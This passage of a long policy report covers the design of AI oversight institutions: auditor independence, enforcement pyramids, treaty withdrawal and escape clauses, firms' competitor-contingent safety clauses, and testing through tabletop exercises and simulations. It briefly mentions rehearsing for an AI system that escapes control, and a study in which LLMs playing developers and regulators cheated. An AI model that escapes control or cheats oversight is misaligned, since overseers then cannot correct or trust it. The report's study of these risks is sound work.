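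The researchers took 473 factories and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years. They made several changes at once:

- The experiment assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

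The old system was largely corrupt. Among factories that still chose their own auditors, audits found 7 per cent over the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements found 59 per cent. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory. Factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than character.

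A small calculation shows why the changes might reinforce each other. Suppose, for illustration, that reporting a violation costs an auditor $1 million in lost future business, and being caught in a false report costs $10 million. If the company chooses the auditor, an honest report is more profitable only if the chance of being caught in a false one is above 10 per cent. If a regulator assigns the auditor, an honest report costs no business, so even a small chance of a second check makes honesty more profitable.

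The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. AI evaluations are also harder to check than smoke measurements. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the two numbers, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its users. Random rechecks would therefore work best for concrete claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it listed, whether monitoring was on, and whether it reported every incident in its logs.

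Even so, the result is a strong reason to change the Accord's arrangement. The signatories could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign auditors from an approved list and repeat some of their work. The main difficulty is that few people have the necessary skills, and many of them move between companies, evaluators and government. Since the work on *Trust but Verify* was completed, for example, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California emergency office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this implies misconduct, but an auditor who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to be lenient with it, whoever pays the fee. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce that problem but would make auditing less attractive.

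California's legislators are considering going further by stationing independent auditors inside AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). These auditors would see much more than a yearly visitor, but they may come to adopt the outlook of the people they work beside and inspect. Rotating them regularly would help prevent this.

### Persuasion with penalties behind it

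In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite tried to settle an old argument over whether regulators should persuade or punish companies. They thought either policy would fail if applied to every company. Persuasion lets a calculating company exploit the regulator, whereas routine punishment wastes money and makes willing companies resentful, so they do only the legal minimum.

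Their solution was a pyramid of enforcement measures. A regulator starts at the base with advice and persuasion, then moves up to a warning, a civil fine, criminal charges, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. It moves back down when the company starts to cooperate. Most cases should end near the base, but only because companies know the regulator can go all the way to the top.

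For example, suppose a developer would gain $10 million by skipping a month of safety tests. A regulator whose only penalty is $1 million can't deter it, even by catching every violation. Now suppose the regulator can also suspend sales after a second violation, which would cost the company $100 million. If the company sees a 25 per cent chance that the regulator will do so, its expected loss is $25 million, and a warning letter may be enough to deter it. These figures are again illustrative. A penalty must still stay within the window that honest companies will accept.

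By this standard, the EU has most of a pyramid, from informal questions to recall. SB 53 has a base and one low step, and the Accord has only a base. Like other graduated sanctions, though, a pyramid suits survivable violations. A regulator facing a potentially catastrophic training run would have to start near the top.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them or sends back weak ones, and the state then punishes violations. SB 53 comes close to this, but it leaves out the important approval step, so California has no power to approve a developer's framework or send back a weak one.

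A regulator that is free to bargain with companies may grow too friendly with them. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed tripartism, in which outside public interest groups watch the regulator. Such a group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and be able to bring a case if the regulator would not. If several groups could compete for the role, a company that captured one would soon face another.

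American AI law gives outside groups almost none of these rights. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from California's public records law, and the RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. The EU goes somewhat further. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and companies that build on a model can file complaints about its developer. Giving campaign groups full access would be risky when the files describe how to make a model more capable or get around its safeguards. A few cleared representatives bound to secrecy could watch the regulator at much lower risk.

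The top of the pyramid is also disputed in Washington. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, and some state laws would be overridden. Anthropic said the override's wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

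There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because an administration could otherwise use safety as an excuse to block a company whose leaders it dislikes, and Anthropic has had public quarrels with this one. But the company holds much of the evidence about an unreleased model, and "imminent" is hard to prove for a risk that nobody has seen before. If a judge required 90 per cent certainty, a model with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe could go on sale. As a compromise, the government could be allowed to delay a model for a few weeks on weaker evidence but need the full proof for a longer ban.

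The override of state laws also matters because state officials brought the only major case over the Hugging Face attack, while the federal government was asking companies to police themselves. Developers would prefer one federal standard to several state ones, and duplicated paperwork does little for safety. A federal law could set common reporting rules and still let states sue companies that deceive the public.

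Some Californian legislators want much stricter oversight. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, SB 27, introduced on 7 December, would limit the share of compute that developers use for AI research, delay their use of new models in that research, and let the state cap how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports the bill, writes that he would not have endorsed it a year earlier because he would have feared it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. The bill would move California from enforcing companies' own promises to setting limits for them, and would give the largest developers a much stronger reason to move work elsewhere.

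### Why companies often comply anyway

Weak penalties don't always lead to widespread cheating. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American companies mostly obeyed environmental rules in the late 1970s and early 1980s, even though inspectors seldom came, rarely punished the violations they found, and imposed fines well below the cost of compliance. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, because a company that cared only about profit should have ignored the rules.

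Harrington's own explanation was that regulators watch some companies more closely than others. Suppose compliance costs 10 a year and the fine is 15. Regulators keep a good list, where a company has a 10 per cent chance of inspection each year, and a bad list, where the chance is 50 per cent. They move a company to the bad list when they find a violation and back to the good list after a clean inspection. The expected fine on the bad list is 7.5 a year, less than the cost of compliance, but a company that keeps cheating stays on that list. If it values each year at 95 per cent of the one before, cheating forever costs it 150 in total, while complying until it gets off the list and then cheating again costs about 70.

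Targeting therefore makes a fine produce some compliance when it would otherwise produce none. In this example, though, the company is on the bad list, and so obeys the rule, only about one year in six. Something else has to explain high rates of compliance. Regulators may treat companies leniently if they report their own violations, and managers may care about their reputation or simply want to obey the law. The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. Norwegian inspections in 2001 found no serious violations but minor ones at about 80 per cent of firms, as one would expect if the authorities punished only serious violations severely.

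Later evidence from Gujarat supports targeting. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) reports an experiment that more than doubled the chance of an inspection at randomly chosen factories. Inspectors cited more violations, but average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator was already using its own judgement to find the worst polluters, and the extra random visits were less likely to reach them.

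An AI regulator could easily use the same method because it would have only a handful of large developers to rank. A company with unexplained incidents could get monthly visits, while one with a clean record and good internal reporting could get one or two a year. Lower penalties for self-reported incidents would also address part of OpenAI's complaint about being singled out.

Otherwise the paradox is little reassurance about AI. The companies in Harrington's data could save some money by polluting, whereas an AI developer that breaks a rule might gain a lead over every rival. Compliance records are also only as reliable as the people who write them. The Gujarat audits reported that 93 per cent of factories complied, when only 41 per cent did. Even a truly high average rate of compliance may not be enough. If each of six frontier developers has a 95 per cent chance of following a vital rule,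 independently of the others, there is about a one in four chance that at least one breaks it.

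## Keeping the arrangement together when a member leaves

North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and no other state followed, whereas the INF Treaty did not survive the withdrawal of one of its two main parties. Designers of an AI oversight institution have to expect some members to leave, so they need to know which departures would lead others to leave and what could prevent that.

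### How one departure causes others

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled group behaviour by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. In his example, 100 people in a square might riot, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the crowd is almost the same, but only one person riots.

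The same thing can happen to a treaty. Suppose one of ten members leaves, and each of the other nine has a threshold for leaving too.

| Thresholds of the other nine | Total departures |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |

Each of the last three rows differs from the first by one step in one member's threshold. Nine members stay in the treaty when that step makes the member most likely to leave next more committed, but only one stays when it makes the most loyal member more committed. The model suggests first reassuring the members closest to leaving, though diplomats may be inclined to start with their most valued allies. The members close to leaving might need a guaranteed supply of chips, help with the cost of monitoring, or quick proof that the departing state has not gained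 a lead.

A gap of one step is fragile, though. In the second row, suppose the member with a threshold of 9 leaves at the same time as the first member, because of an election at home. With two departures, both members with a threshold of 2 follow, and then everyone else does. For the arrangement to survive any f simultaneous departures, every remaining member needs a threshold above f. To withstand two, the institution would have to raise the thresholds of the two members most likely to follow from 2 to 3.

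Real governments are also less predictable than the model assumes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person some chance of acting before reaching the threshold, or of failing to act after it. They found that a little randomness makes the result less sensitive to a single missing threshold, because someone eventually acts early. With one of their settings, and thresholds measured as shares of the group, each of the two members with a threshold of 2 would have about a 12 per cent chance of leaving per period after the first departure, compared with about 0.25 per cent for a member with a threshold of 4. A narrow gap in the thresholds therefore mostly delays further departures, and the institution should use that time to widen the gap.

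Nobody can directly observe a member's threshold for leaving, and Granovetter's original article did not test the model on real events. Governments sometimes announce their thresholds. In April 1938 France said it would keep to a limit on battleships unless another European power exceeded it, according to *NAVY STRENGTH*, a newspaper report. But a member that expects a reward for staying has a reason to exaggerate how ready it is to leave. It would be safer to base help on things outsiders can measure, such as how exposed a member is to the state that left.

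Thresholds also depend on who leaves. In the example of ten states with 100 units of compute, state B might ignore the departure of four small states but leave the day after state A does. Favours to the small states would not prevent that. To stay, B would need to know that A's chips were out of use or that the remaining members could stop A's project.

### Notice periods and escape clauses

Most treaties let members leave. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of a sample of international agreements and escape clauses, which suspend a duty without ending membership, in 19 per cent. About 6 per cent had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or fixed end date. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the book that contains this chapter, she argues that notice periods, which some lawyers treat as boilerplate, tend to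 be longer in treaties that members would be tempted to break.

A notice period gives the other members time to prepare and the departing government time to change its mind. The International Criminal Court requires a year's notice before a member leaves. Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia all gave notice in late 2016, but only Burundi left. A South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, notes that South Africa and the Gambia both withdrew their notices.

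A treaty can keep some duties in force after a member leaves. Helfer cites investment treaties whose "survival clauses" protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after a country withdraws. An AI treaty could similarly keep any chip a state bought as a member under inspection for the rest of the chip's useful life. This would address the risk that a state joins, stockpiles chips and then leaves.

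An escape clause is meant to make leaving unnecessary. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model governments that can't foresee how much pressure their industries will put on them. A government under unusual pressure temporarily breaks the rule, pays an agreed penalty and then returns, and nobody retaliates. They conclude that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided the penalty is neither too low nor too high.

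The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier show why an escape clause can keep a state in the agreement. Each future period of mutual restraint is worth 2 more than a race. If a state gives each period 0.9 times the weight of the one before, keeping the agreement alive is worth 18. Suppose breaking the rules gains a state 2 in an ordinary period and 25 in a crisis. Without an escape clause, the state obeys in ordinary periods, but in a crisis it breaks the rules and the agreement ends. If the agreement has an escape clause with a penalty between 2 and 18, the state still obeys in ordinary periods, but in a crisis it accepts the penalty and stays. The state would use the clause all the time if the penalty were below 2, and would rather leave if it were above 18.

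Escape clauses work for tariffs because a government can remove a tariff the next year. A state that spends six months training a forbidden model will still have the model after it pays the penalty. Escape clauses therefore suit AI rules whose breach does little lasting damage, such as reporting deadlines or limits on how members use existing models, but not the limit on training itself. Rosendorff and Milner observe that some arms control agreements, such as the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, have no escape clause.

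### The battleship escalator

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 was designed to work even though Japan, a major naval power, had walked out of the negotiations. The United States, Britain and France agreed to limit battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. If Japan or Italy did not accept the gun limit by April 1937, it would automatically rise to 16 inches, which it did.

Article 25, known as the escalator clause, let any member exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required if a country outside the treaty ordered, built or acquired a ship that broke them. The member first had to tell the other members exactly what it planned and why. They would then consult to keep the departure as small as possible, and after three months each member could go ahead.

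The members used the clause in 1938, on weak evidence. In a telegram to London, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), Cordell Hull conceded that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of a ship over the limit. He relied on Japan's refusal to say what it was building. He also wanted no new upper limit, but when the talks ended on 30 June, the United States, Britain and France signed one of 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, Britain's navy minister, told Parliament that this was the lowest figure they could agree on, and that Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938).

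The suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November. The clause let the members respond without abandoning the treaty, and their consultation produced a ceiling that the most powerful member had not wanted. War broke out fourteen months later, so nobody knows how long that ceiling would have lasted.

An AI treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could have a similar clause. If an outsider completed a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, members could agree to match it and go no further. Each member would then have an alternative to leaving, which might stop a cascade of departures. However, a second dangerous training run may only add to the danger from the first, whereas a battleship offsets an enemy's battleship. The clause would also let an outsider raise everyone's limit by exceeding it or appearing to exceed it.

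A better version for AI would try other measures before raising the training limit. Proof of a large training run outside the treaty could automatically trigger more inspections, tighter chip controls and extra money for defence, while raising the limit would need a separate vote. The three-month consultation would also have to be shorter, because it would take up almost a third of the ten months the ten states had before a forbidden run could start.

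### Leaving under MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has no end date. A member may leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, wording that comes from older arms treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.

During those 12 months, the departing state must help the others confirm that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. Under their supervision, it must send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines out of the country or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it remains subject to the draft's Protective Actions, up to military strikes, if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they have found little precedent for terms this strict, but justify them by the risk that if one state left to race toward superintelligence, other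 members would follow.

The article sets no timetable within the year for giving up chips, and it needs one. Suppose state A, with 40 units of compute, gives notice and then defies the inspectors. The forbidden model takes 20 units running for a year, so A could finish it in six months if it kept all its chips. If A gave them up at a steady rate over the full 12 months, it could still finish the model on the last day, but over six months it would get only halfway. The article should therefore require a departing state to give up its chips early in the notice period, starting with the largest clusters.

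A state that is leaving in order to race will probably refuse to give up any chips. The terms are still useful then, because refusing would be an open breach by a current member, and the others would not have to wait for evidence of a training run. But a breach by the United States or China would leave the rest with few good options. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures governments could add, such as giving each of the two countries switches to permanently disable the other's clusters, or placing key data centres in third countries that could seize them.

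The main objection is that governments won't join a treaty they can't leave with their power intact. A superpower would be putting its AI industry within reach of its rival, and a later government could not reverse that decision. Rosendorff and Milner cite a related argument by the political scientist James Fearon that states bargain harder over an agreement's terms the longer it is likely to last, which can delay or prevent the agreement.

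MIRI replies that if leading governments were frightened enough to sign such a treaty, neither refusing to join nor leaving would look attractive, because states outside it would face chip controls and the threat of disruption. The designers don't insist on these exact terms and expect governments to negotiate them.

The reply works when a state would lose more by staying out than by joining. Suppose, for illustration, that membership is worth 8 to a state, but the state sees a 10 per cent chance that it will later want to leave and lose chips worth 100. The expected loss from leaving is 10, so joining is worth −2, and the state would stay out if it lost nothing by doing so. If staying out meant losing 5 because it was cut off from chips, it would join. Most small states are in this second position, but the two founders would have to be motivated mainly by fear of superintelligence itself.

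Milder exit terms at the start could help persuade the founding states to join. The treaty could initially require a departing state to give up only the chips it had acquired as a member, then extend the requirement to the rest once verification had worked for a few years. However, this would make leaving easier in the early years, when members trust each other least.

### When a rival company drops its safeguards

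AI companies face the same problem even without a treaty. A company that keeps to its safety framework may lose ground to a rival with weaker safeguards or none.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but in August the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

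In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

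OpenAI's clause permits it to do less after a single rival does less, a threshold of 1 in Granovetter's terms. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, includes "competitor-contingent commitments" to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Like a treaty that takes effect only after enough states ratify it, this kind of commitment can't start a race to the bottom, but it may never come into force.

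Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence others. It says this situation has not yet arisen. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but he prefers that it do so openly rather than break them silently later.

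A rival's recklessness does not, however, make anyone else's model safer. Suppose one reckless developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and five careful ones have a 1 per cent chance each, all independent. The combined risk is about 14 per cent. If the five relax their precautions until each has a 5 per cent chance, the combined risk rises to about 30 per cent. Relaxing would be safer only if staying strict raised the reckless developer's risk from 10 per cent to more than about 27. That could happen if the careful developers' research or example restrains the others a great deal. But a company with revenue at stake is badly placed to judge whether it has that effect. On these numbers, OpenAI could rarely use the clause without breaking its promise not to increase the overall risk.

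OpenAI's conduct also suggests that a leading company can slow down for a while without a guarantee from its rivals. After the Hugging Face attack and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Two weeks is a short time, and the company had just suffered a public failure, so this is weak evidence about a year-long pause.

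If companies keep such clauses, they could copy the better parts of the naval treaty. A company would notify an outside body before lowering a safeguard, show its evidence about the rival, and wait a fixed period while the body tried to persuade the rival to improve. OpenAI's four conditions don't cover restoring the old safeguards once the rival improves, so it would be useful to add a date for restoring them. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of every relevant frontier developer, which would remove much of the reason for the clauses.

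### What should survive a collapse

Some arrangements become more valuable when a treaty fails, so they should not legally depend on it. The clearest case is an incident channel such as the one the United States and China agreed to in September 2026, because two governments that have just resumed racing are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The parties to the 1936 naval treaty attached a protocol expressing the "hope" that they would keep exchanging information about their ships after the treaty expired. A separate agreement with its own staff and budget would be more durable than such a protocol.

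Smaller agreements can also outlast the main one. If the limit on training collapsed, the two powers could fall back on the early steps of MIRI's gradual path, such as notices of large training runs and the promise about cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the two exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, covering each system's capabilities, hardware and data centre locations, but not its weights or algorithms. Each agreement should have its own exit clause, so that a government angry about one doesn't have to leave them all.

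Governments can prepare their defences without a rival's agreement. They can protect model weights from theft, repair weaknesses in essential services and rehearse their response to an AI system that escapes control. Scher and colleagues recommend holding such rehearsals now, but they doubt that defence alone would be enough, because some attacks may stay easier to carry out than to stop. The work is still useful whether or not the treaty holds, and members who feel less exposed may be less likely to leave it.

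Finally, members should agree in advance how restraint would resume after a breakdown. The naval treaty let a member at war suspend its obligations, and required the parties to consult afterwards on a date for restoring them. Without such a rule, one false alarm could end an agreement permanently. Suppose a breakdown that nobody wanted has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. If every breakdown is final, the agreement has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If restraint resumes a year after each breakdown, the members show restraint about 95 per cent of the time in the long run.

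By default, the limits should probably return on a fixed date, perhaps six months after the suspension begins, unless the members vote to extend the suspension. Inspectors should keep their equipment in place and their lists of chips up to date in the meantime, since rebuilding those could take longer than the suspension. The old training limit might no longer be enough, because any model a member trained during the suspension would still exist, along with whatever its developers had learned. The returning members would first have to declare what they had built and decide who may run it.

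## Testing a design for robustness

Designers can find many weaknesses in an oversight institution before any state joins it. The first four tests below suit a draft or a trial, and the last three need a working institution.

| Test | What testers can learn | What they can't learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial review of the text | Loopholes, missing deadlines, false assumptions about members | How likely anyone is to exploit them |
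| Tabletop exercise | Who is unsure of their role, and which facts officials lack | What governments would do with real stakes |
| Simulation with self-interested players | Which payoffs let cheating spread | Whether those payoffs are realistic |
| Pilot inspection | Costs, access problems, faulty equipment | How a host that wanted to cheat would behave |
| Planted violation | How often inspectors find a known kind of cheating | How they would do against a kind nobody planted |
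| Surprise drill | How long people take to respond | Whether they would really punish an ally |
| Audit of the overseers | Patterns of favouritism or carelessness | A single well-hidden favour |

### A treaty read from inside China

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. Each country would have a regulator, independent of its politicians, that could stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. A reviewer in a short policy sprint asked how this would work in China and found four assumptions that might fail there.

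The plan assumes that regulators can defy powerful people. In China they may face pressure from the central government, local governments and companies at once. The reviewer's examples include attempts to regulate electricity independently in the early 2000s and the halted share sale of the financial company Ant Group in 2020. The Ant case is better evidence of political control than of weak enforcement, since regulators stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale two days before trading was to begin. The proposed fix is to ask for competence and transparency instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way, with IAEA inspectors working alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries.

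Local officials might not enforce national rules either. Their superiors reward them for growth and investment, so they may protect a successful AI company. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local governments. This is the review's best evidence because it includes both a failure and a remedy that worked. An AI treaty could require similar central teams. International staff could also supply local offices with equipment and training, which would let the staff see what those offices do without accusing anyone.

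Companies might find ways around the licensing rules while their own oversight committees approve the paperwork. The reviewer points to the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data. One retailer's conduct is weak evidence that Chinese AI developers would cheat more than others. The fixes are mostly the chip and data-centre checks described earlier. A more unusual fix would have the Communist Party committees inside Chinese technology companies watch for violations, provided the Party wanted them to.

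The plan also assumes that China's government will keep wanting the treaty. China has a reason to comply while it imports its best chips, but that reason weakens as it learns to make its own. *A Narrow Path* addresses defection by a state only in its second phase, when the moratorium is in place. The reviewer would add sanctions, access to chips and markets, and an early promise to share the benefits of safe AI. Huawei's small output suggests that the chip incentive will last some years. But several repairs to the plan's other assumptions would give China's government more control, which would make it more dangerous if that government changed its mind.

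All of this evidence comes from other industries, so it identifies ways the treaty could fail without showing how likely they are. The reviewer also thinks that the United States and its companies may currently be the bigger obstacle to an agreement. A similar review of the United States would ask:

- **Regulators.** Could a president dismiss the chief inspector after an unwelcome finding? When Congress wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The same exception in an AI treaty could close any American data centre to inspectors.
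- **Local enforcement.** Would states that compete for data centres help inspectors find violations in them? If a federal law overrode state AI laws, who would bring the cases that state attorneys general bring now?
- **Companies.** Would developers report everything? California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI did not publicly disclose most of its incidents.
- **National incentives.** Would the next president stay? A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, while a president can leave an agreement that a predecessor made alone, as happened with Iran in 2018.

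Reviewers can challenge a plan's estimates as well as its institutions. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China pause frontier development, from 2035 to 2040 in its scenario. The group gives a covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that China would not attempt one. A reader of the group's blog objected that China would gain from slowing America down even if its covert project failed. But China would also get that slowdown by complying, so the objection explains why a state that planned to cheat would sign without showing that cheating would be better than complying.

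### Exercises with officials

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials in an invented crisis. According to Girven, the American research institute RAND had run nine AI scenarios 52 times in total by October 2025, for more than 1,400 player hours.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six RAND exercises in which players faced a scenario where China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants' recommendations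 also depended on a few prior judgements, such as whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats or only worsens existing ones.

Members of an oversight council would probably bring similar disagreements to the same alarm, which is another reason to agree on responses in advance.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and in the second round an open-weight model with similar abilities and few safeguards appeared. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and any action against the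 developer would target a company their government had funded. International negotiations were too slow to help. An AI institution could fix the first two problems cheaply, with written thresholds and its own evaluators.

A good record in exercises is weak evidence that a design is robust. If a design would fail in a quarter of crises, it would still pass ten independent exercises in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Starting assumptions can also decide the result. In one game, a cautious and competent American government proposed a pause and the human players won easily. In another, China was the cautious and competent power, but it couldn't persuade even its economic partners to support its proposal, and the AI side won.

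The choice of referee also matters, because the referee decides whether each move succeeds. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applied traditional wargaming methods to AI referees, but used scripted moves and no human participants, so it can't show how such referees would handle real officials.

The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how to intervene to stop China's AI development. A coalition should also rehearse how it would respond if one of its members intervened without permission.

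### Simulated players and real ones

Testing a design with evolutionary game theory takes fewer resources. A modeller gives each type of player several strategies, and the strategies with higher payoffs spread as other players copy them. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), a user can adopt a product or refuse it, a developer can build it safely or unsafely, and a regulator can enforce the rules or ignore them.

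A developer in this game earns 4 when the user adopts its product, spends 0.5 on safety if it complies, and loses 1.5 if an active regulator catches it cheating. Complying is therefore more profitable than cheating only if the chance of enforcement is above one-third. In the low-cost version, the regulator spends 0.5 on enforcement and another 0.5 on punishing a cheat, so it needs a reward of more than 1 for each cheat it catches. But if every developer complies, the regulator earns no rewards and saves 0.5 by not enforcing, which makes cheating more profitable again.

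Users could break this cycle by adopting products only when the regulator has a good reputation, because a lax regulator would then lose its income. Buscemi and colleagues tested this with AI models playing the users, developers and regulators. In single games, OpenAI's GPT-4o became more trusting and compliant, while Mistral Large mostly refused products as a user and cheated as a developer and regulator. Testing only one of these models would have led a designer to the wrong general conclusion.

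*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. Investigating costs money but always gives a correct report, while guesses are sometimes wrong. Suppose guesses are wrong half the time, and a correct report earns 2 in reputation while a wrong one loses 2 (illustrative values). A commentator whose advice users follow will then investigate only if it costs less than 2. Anyone who audits an overseer likewise needs to lose something when they are wrong.

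Testers should also vary the starting mix of behaviour. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) used 64 starting mixes, and its model reached full compliance when rewards were high and punishment was severe. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist, but the model can't test for regulatory capture because its regulators are part of the rules rather than players. All of these results depend on payoffs that the modellers chose.

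Experiments with people show where such models may be too simple. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also increased the winner's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

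People were no more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, contrary to the hypothesis the researchers had registered in advance. An exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned, suggested that people responded to the race itself. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival did, and when they were behind. If governments behave similarly, prompt proof of a rival's restraint may do more to encourage caution than another warning about the danger, though this evidence comes from a game played for small stakes.

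AI models are poor substitutes for people in this game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Are More Diverse* that seven models' rates of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 to 83 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. One model came close, at 54 per cent, but people's sequences of choices were much more varied than any model's. In a separate check, a small model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time.

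The wording of a scenario can also change the result. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play out the dispute over Greenland 3,604 times, in roles that included the United States, Denmark and NATO. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. AI players may still be useful for finding moves that nobody had considered, but testers shouldn't use them to estimate how often governments would make those moves.

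A design that passes all these tests at first can still fail later. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a leader and a follower pause development while their computing power keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind, but it would need 12 months rather than six to catch a leader that had stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more chips.

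Gan calculates that the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating only while this catch-up time was at least 6.9 months, which it is until month 18.9. Doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out an agreement from the start, and halving it would extend the agreement only to month 31.8, while the pause in *AI 2040* lasts 60 months. These figures come from an invented scenario and aren't a forecast of when a real agreement would fail. But the same problem is plausible in any pause that lets chips accumulate. A cap on chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, should reduce it.

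### Testing inspectors and overseers

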